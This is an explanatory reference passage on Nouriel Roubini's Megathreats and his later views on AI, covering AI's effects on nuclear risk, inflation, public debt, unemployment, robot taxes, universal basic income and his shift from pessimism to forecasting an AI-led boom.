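The book has less on how AI might start or worsen a war. Reaction's review, *Dr Doom will see you now*, criticizes Roubini for writing more about economic competition with China than about fighting, and for having "virtually nothing" on the renewed threat of nuclear conflict. But two months after publication, he told Chui that a conventional war between great powers would become unconventional within months, if not weeks.

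At an event in New York on 3 December 2026, Roubini called for a consensus that AI must never have full control of nuclear weapons, according to China Daily's *纽约大学荣誉教授鲁比尼：人类必须保有协调机制 不能让AI按下核战争的按钮* (2026). CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents had already affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

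But a human can make that decision based on false information from an AI. CCTV News also describes an incident that CNN reported in September 2026, in which an American military AI system wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. Humans were in charge throughout, and US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that an analyst had produced it with AI. A president with a few minutes to respond to a similar false report could order a nuclear strike without breaking Roubini's proposed rule.

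Being able to ask the other side what is happening would help more in such a case. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The agreement is also some evidence against the bleakest version of Roubini's forecast, since the rivals cooperated on the technology they are competing over.

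### Climate change and pandemics

AI might reduce the threats from disease and climate change. Roubini's best example is AlphaFold2, a DeepMind program that in 2020 solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, which researchers had failed to solve for five decades. Many drugs work by attaching to proteins, so knowing a protein's shape can help researchers find treatments, including for a new virus. Someone would still have to test and manufacture the drugs and get them to patients.

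He is vaguer about the climate. In the book he wonders whether climate change will destroy the planet "before rational machines come to the rescue", but he does not explain what the machines would do. In the 2024 essay his main hope is fusion energy, if someone can build a commercial reactor within 15 years. Cheap, clean power could then help desalinate water and grow food for ten billion people. Roubini treats fusion as separate from AI and does not claim that AI will deliver it.

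More intelligence would not remove every obstacle. According to Forward Observer's summary, Roubini thinks carbon taxes might be enough to curb emissions but are unpopular. Governments have known about these taxes for decades, and a recommendation from an AI would not make them more popular.

### Can AI both worsen and relieve a stagflationary crisis?

Roubini sets his eleven stagflationary forces against technology, which lowers costs and raises growth. According to Fortune's (2022) summary of his argument, innovation, globalization, and relative geopolitical calm helped keep inflation low after the Cold War. Technology alone could outweigh all eleven forces if its effect were large enough.

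AI also changes some of the eleven. It makes ageing and migration limits less inflationary by replacing scarce workers, and it makes factories cheaper to bring home, because wages matter less when robots do the work. But it can also make cyberattacks worse and deepen the split between the United States and China. If it increases inequality, it strengthens demands for policies that raise wages. The AI chapter also includes a warning from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke that companies' pricing algorithms could raise prices by monitoring and adjusting to one another, with the same effect as collusion between executives.

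The effects also arrive at different times. Companies must build data centres before they can benefit from them, and construction uses workers, equipment and electricity that other businesses want. An AI boom can therefore add to inflation at first and reduce it years later, and a debt crisis could come in between.

Roubini's two forecasts conflict at a deeper level. Stagflation requires rising prices, but underconsumption tends to lower them because companies cannot sell what they produce. A crisis that began with mass unemployment from AI would look more like 2008 than the 1970s, and central banks would again be free to support the economy. He can expect stagflation first and underconsumption later, but if both occurred together at full strength, their effects on prices would largely cancel out. Their effects on debt would not cancel out, because falling wages make a mortgage harder to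 repay even when inflation is low.

The outcome for government debt depends on three numbers: the average interest rate (r), the growth rate of GDP (g), and the primary deficit, which is non-interest spending minus revenue, as a share of GDP. Both rates include inflation.

next year's debt ratio = this year's × (1 + r)/(1 + g) + primary deficit

The following example is this reference's own, not Roubini's. A government starts with debt of 100% of GDP and pays 3% interest.

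| Case | Growth | Primary deficit | Debt after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI boom | 2% | 3% of GDP | about 142% of GDP |
| AI boom | 5% | 3% of GDP | about 110% of GDP |
| AI boom, with less revenue from taxes on wages | 5% | 6% of GDP | about 138% of GDP |

Faster growth saves the government 32 points of GDP in the second case, but the debt ratio still rises. In the first year, growth shrinks the old debt from 100% of GDP to 98.1%, but the deficit adds 3 points. In the third case, the larger deficit cancels nearly all the benefit of the boom.

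The third case could happen because governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, made this point in a conversation with Huang that Qi reports. He thinks AI may raise returns to capital and lower returns to labour, which would reduce tax revenue. The shift would have to be very large to double the deficit in the example from 3% to 6% of GDP. If a government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, it loses revenue worth 3% of GDP only when a fifth of GDP moves from wages to profits. Benefits for the unemployed could bring the deficit to 6% sooner, and higher taxes on profits could prevent it.

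The second case may also be too hopeful. An investment boom can push up interest rates, and at 5% interest the debt would reach 130% of GDP instead of 110%. It would also reach 130% if AI added three points to real growth but took two points off inflation, since g would then be only 3%. Lower inflation helps consumers, but it means growth does less to ease the burden of governments' old, fixed-rate debts.

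Roubini does not expect an AI boom to be enough to remove the debt threat. Bu reports in *“末日博士”鲁比尼：AI并非泡沫，真正危险的是这四件事* that, before the November 2026 elections, Roubini told Bloomberg the boom was real and not a bubble, but that bond yields could still rise and squeeze demand if governments did not reduce their deficits. Even if public debt became easier to carry, households could be in trouble. When the gains from AI go to people with few debts, national income can grow faster than debt while indebted workers lose the wages they need to repay what they owe.

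## The book's remedies and Roubini's later view of AI

If AI moves income from workers to the owners of machines, governments can tax the owners and move some of it back. Roubini proposes this at the end of the AI chapter, after explaining why better education would not be enough.

A modest improvement in skills used to bring a better job and a higher wage. Roubini argues that it brings much less when even entry-level jobs require advanced degrees, and even less when AI takes over skilled work. Many people also lack the talent or desire to program computers, write successful novels or start companies. He accepts that training for a more automated economy might save some incomes. His argument depends on his forecast that the number of jobs will shrink. If health care keeps adding jobs that require a credential, as the McKinsey study of the next decade forecasts, training more nurses will still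 raise incomes.

### Taxing the winners

Roubini regards a tax on robots as almost the same as a tax on their owners. The owners pay in both cases, but the effect on jobs differs. Suppose a worker costs a company $45,000 a year and a robot that does the same work costs $40,000. A $10,000 tax on the robot makes the worker cheaper, so the company keeps the worker. A 30% tax on profits takes only $1,500 of the $5,000 saving, so the company still buys the robot. The robot tax protects jobs but slows productivity growth, while the profit tax allows automation and shares out part of the gain.

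The government could pass the money on as a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. People would spend most of it, which would support demand for the goods that robots make. Universal basic provision would give people more public services, and would protect them better if, say, medical costs rose faster than a cash payment. Some proposals require community service in return for the cash, which might make a UBI more popular but would also make it conditional.

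Roubini's most radical suggestion is to give every person a share in all firms, so that people receive profits even if their wages fall. He calls this "a form of socialism", because workers would own the means of production. He expects people who denounce such ideas today to demand them once algorithms perform brain surgery. Shares would give people firmer rights than a UBI, which a legislature could cut in any budget. But people short of money would be tempted to sell their shares, and ownership could become concentrated again unless the law limited sales.

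The AI chapter, as Horizons published it, doesn't estimate what any of this would cost. In November 2022, in Daniel's interview *Fortune speaks to Nouriel Roubini* (2022), Roubini called a UBI "impossible" at present because paying every American $1,000 a month would cost 20% of GDP. That figure is somewhat too high. The payment would come to $12,000 a year per person, or about 16% of 2022 GDP per person, which was about $77,000. The net cost would be lower still, because richer people would pay much of the money back in tax and the UBI could replace some existing benefits. Even so, the gross cost would equal about four-fifths of federal revenue that year.

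Roubini thought a universal basic income (UBI) would solve the income problem, but he was not sure that either the winners or the people left behind would accept it. He told Daniel that people want the dignity of work, not a welfare cheque for the rest of their lives. In the book he imagines people without jobs playing video games all day and dying of drug overdoses.

He is also wary of such taxes when discussing debt. In an interview with Project Syndicate, he warned that taxes on wealth or capital can reduce investment and growth, and said that progressive taxation has historically had only a modest effect on inequality. Trade is a discouraging precedent because globalization made economies richer overall, and governments could have taxed the winners to compensate workers who lost their jobs. Roubini told the McKinsey Global Institute that "in practice, we never did that".

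Roubini expects AI to be different because he thinks the alternative is revolution. AI would certainly hurt more people than trade did, including educated professionals with political influence. But it could also weaken them, since employers who no longer need workers have no reason to fear a strike. Their bargaining power would then come more from their votes than from their labour, so the remedy depends on democracy surviving the other megathreats.

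### The other remedies and the happy ending

Most of his remedies for the other threats have drawbacks too. His advice on debt is to "choose your poison", as quoted in Thornhill's (2022) Financial Times review, *Megathreats by Nouriel Roubini*. If everyone saves at once to pay off debts, spending and incomes fall. Defaults cause chaos and can shut borrowers out of credit markets, bailouts encourage recklessness, and inflation hurts lenders and helps only countries that borrow in their own currency. To pay for ageing populations, governments can raise taxes, cut benefits or admit more immigrants, but they risk angering the young or provoking a backlash against immigration. According to Forward Observer, Roubini would make banks hold more capital and have central banks raise interest rates before a bubble grows, though he thinks politics sways central bankers too easily. He would keep trade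 open and expand the safety net for workers who lose from it, which requires money that indebted governments lack. He wants an American industrial policy to compete with China's subsidies. He thinks the climate remedies that could work on a large enough scale, such as a global carbon tax or removing carbon dioxide from the air, are politically impossible or too expensive.

Faster growth would make many of these costs easier to bear, and Roubini's utopian chapter depends on it. If the economy grew by more than 5% a year, GDP would double within about 14 years. Tax revenue would rise, debts would be easier to carry unless deficits were very large, and governments could afford a UBI.

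The growth would come from technology, above all AI and perhaps nuclear fusion. Woodman adds in *High alert* that the chapter considers whether AI could protect people from deadlier pandemics and whether automation could make finance less prone to booms and busts. Roubini sums up the hope by writing that "computers poised to displace us must come to our rescue".

Roubini wants growth that benefits everyone, but his AI chapter predicts growth that benefits a few, and underconsumption could end that growth early. The government would therefore have to start redistributing before the boom was large enough to pay for it, which would mean borrowing more or taxing companies while they were still investing.

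Roubini judged the dystopian outcome more likely and wrote that "calamity seems near certain". He told Project Syndicate that he was describing how the world is likely to be, not how it should be. Older voters will not pay to prevent a future they will never see, and younger people often do not vote. A country that cuts its emissions gains little unless others do the same, and rivalry between the United States and China makes cooperation harder.

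### What reviewers made of the remedies

Thornhill complained that Roubini gives only seven pages to a more hopeful future and doesn't note that people have survived terrible times before. The world looked bleak in 1941, but the Allies defeated fascism, and great crises have often led to collective action that nobody foresaw. This is a fair point about prediction, but it offers little comfort because that victory took a world war. Thornhill was pleased that one of his articles on fusion had encouraged Roubini, but warned that plentiful fusion power was still decades away. He still agreed with the conclusion that "we had better bet on AI".

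Howard Davies, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, found the last chapters "strangely bathetic", an anticlimax after so many disasters. In *Dr Doom Strikes Again*, he pointed out that Roubini advises investors to hold more cash, which will not stop the planet warming. That is a little unfair, because Roubini was advising people on how to protect their savings, not proposing climate policy. Davies's other objection is stronger. He argued that a universal basic income might help people who lose their jobs to robots, but only if the economy starts growing again, and most of the book explains why it will not.

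Roubini answers the complaint about the seven pages by saying that each chapter discusses solutions. The AI chapter does, but only in a few paragraphs near the end. He gives no tax rate, payment size or plan for moving from one system to the other there, and he doesn't say what a government should do first.

*Capitalism's 'Megathreats'*, a review from the Trotskyist Committee for a Workers' International, praises Roubini's diagnosis but calls him "imprisoned within capitalism". It argues that some countries may adopt a basic income without resolving the underlying crisis, and calls for a global plan for AI under the democratic control of workers. The objection applies well to a basic income, because the same people would still own the machines, decide what to build and have the money to lobby against the tax that funds it. It applies less well to Roubini's proposal to give everyone shares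 in all firms, which the review does not mention, though millions of small shareholders might still have little say in how managers used AI.

### From "Dr. Doom" to "Dr. Boom"

Roubini began to sound more hopeful about a year after the book. His late-2023 essay on the megathreats appeared on a New Zealand site as *Nouriel Roubini predicts a bright future*, but the title omits most of his conditions. He wrote that the future "could be bright" if people first survived "the next few decades of instability and chaos". In what he called an extreme scenario, the economy would be growing by 10% a year two decades later, with 80% of workers unemployed. Growth that fast could pay for a universal basic income. But earlier in the essay, he listed help for displaced workers among the expenses that would push governments deeper into debt, and said these costs would remain large even if automation made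 growth surge.

In 2022 Roubini expected stagflationary forces to outweigh the gains from technology, but by late 2025 he expected a boom within a few years. Fortune (2025) reports his estimate that America's potential growth, the rate it can sustain without rising inflation, could double from 2% to 4% by 2030. Goldman Sachs expected 2.3% in the early 2030s. Roubini's new slogan was "tech trumps tariffs", and The Irish Times' *How Dr Gloom became Dr Boom* (2025) quotes a paper in which he argues that AI-led investment will probably outweigh any stagflationary drag. In January 2026 he put the ratio of technology's boost to that drag at four to one, according to Bloomberg's *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics* (2026). At that ratio, if technology adds two percentage points to growth, tariffs, deficits and geopolitics together subtract about half a point.

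Roubini denies that he has contradicted himself. In a television interview from early 2026, available on Dailymotion, he says that the book allowed for a utopian outcome if certain technologies arrived, and that they have since arrived. His examples are ChatGPT, progress in quantum computing and proof that fusion can work. Thornhill's review confirms that the book included this possibility, and it is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes. But the evidence he names is uneven, because AI has advanced very quickly while nobody yet sells electricity from fusion.

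He also argues in the interview that faster growth will push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. He expects a real rate of at least 3% if growth is 3% or 4%. Governments would then pay more interest, which weakens another of his claims, quoted by The Irish Times, that higher growth will make debts more sustainable.

Roubini's optimism does not extend to jobs in the long run. He expects investment in data centres and other projects to increase the demand for workers for a few years, even as graduates struggle to find first jobs. After that, he expects permanent technological unemployment. *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income* (Ma, 2026) reports his forecast, given to Bloomberg in July 2026, that American growth would reach up to 4% by the end of the decade, 6% by 2040 and 10% by 2050. He said governments would then either tax the winners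 and pay everyone a universal basic income, or adopt "some form of socialism" by taking stakes in the big technology companies. When the interviewer pressed him, he said this was an optimistic forecast, because it assumed 10% growth and "machines doing all the work".

In September, Roubini told Bloomberg that AI was not a bubble, but he still had worries besides bond yields. Bu lists a possible fall in share prices, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and an escalation of the war with Iran after the American midterm elections. War and government debt are both megathreats from the book, so he still believed in them but had come to think that the AI boom was stronger.

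Eastmoney's *AI未来将美国失业率推升至80%* (2026) reports that in November he repeated the forecast of 10% growth by 2050 and said that unemployment could reach 80%. Roubini had already used both figures in 2023 and early 2026, though BigGo Finance's *'Dr. Doom' Roubini Turns Bearish on AI* (2026) treats the November remarks as a sharp turn towards pessimism. Between the book and late 2026 he changed his mind about how likely a boom was and how large it could be, but not about mass job loss or the need to redistribute.

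In 2023, 80% unemployment was part of an extreme scenario, but by early 2026 Roubini called the combination of 10% growth and 80% unemployment "my bet". He has not given better support for the figure or explained why it should be 80% and not 30%. The date has also moved, from roughly 2043 in the 2023 essay to 2045 in the headline of Taggart's 2025 interview, *Nouriel Roubini*, and then to 2050. The official unemployment rate would probably never reach 80%, because it counts only people who are looking for work, and many people living on a UBI would stop looking.

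### Could growth pay for it?

If growth rises steadily along the path that Roubini gave in July, the American economy will be about four times as large in 2050 as in 2026, compared with 1.6 times at a constant 2%. The 16% of GDP that would have paid each American $1,000 a month in 2022 could then pay roughly $4,000 a month at 2022 prices, if the population did not grow. This is the best case for his optimism, but it assumes a great deal. With only a fifth of the workforce employed, output per worker would have to be about twenty times what it is now. No country at the technological frontier has done anything similar. China grew by about 10% a year for three decades, but largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had.

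Even if the money exists, governments must collect it. Roubini argues that they have begun to, and that the United States already has a kind of means-tested UBI, with top earners in New York City paying a marginal income tax rate of 54%. But a UBI goes to everyone, so expanding means-tested benefits, which shrink as a person earns more, does not produce one. The 54% rate also applies mainly to salaries. People who get rich from AI will often do so through rising share prices, and the federal government taxes those gains at a lower rate and only when they sell.

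Public stakes in AI companies would avoid that problem, and Ma notes a report that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5%. But corporate profits are roughly a tenth of American GDP, so even a 5% stake in every company in the country would bring in only about 0.5% of GDP, far less than the 16% needed for $1,000 a month. Profits would take a larger share in the economy Roubini predicts, but even if they rose to 60% of GDP, the stakes would bring in only 3%.

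In November Roubini added universal health care and a universal inheritance to his list of options. He saw signs that redistribution was already under way, pointing to large donations by business leaders to "Trump Accounts", government-backed investment accounts for children, and to growing discussion of wealth taxes. But donations are voluntary, and California had recently rejected a proposed 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Roubini also warns in his book that very high taxes would drive many billionaires to move elsewhere, leaving the government with less to redistribute.
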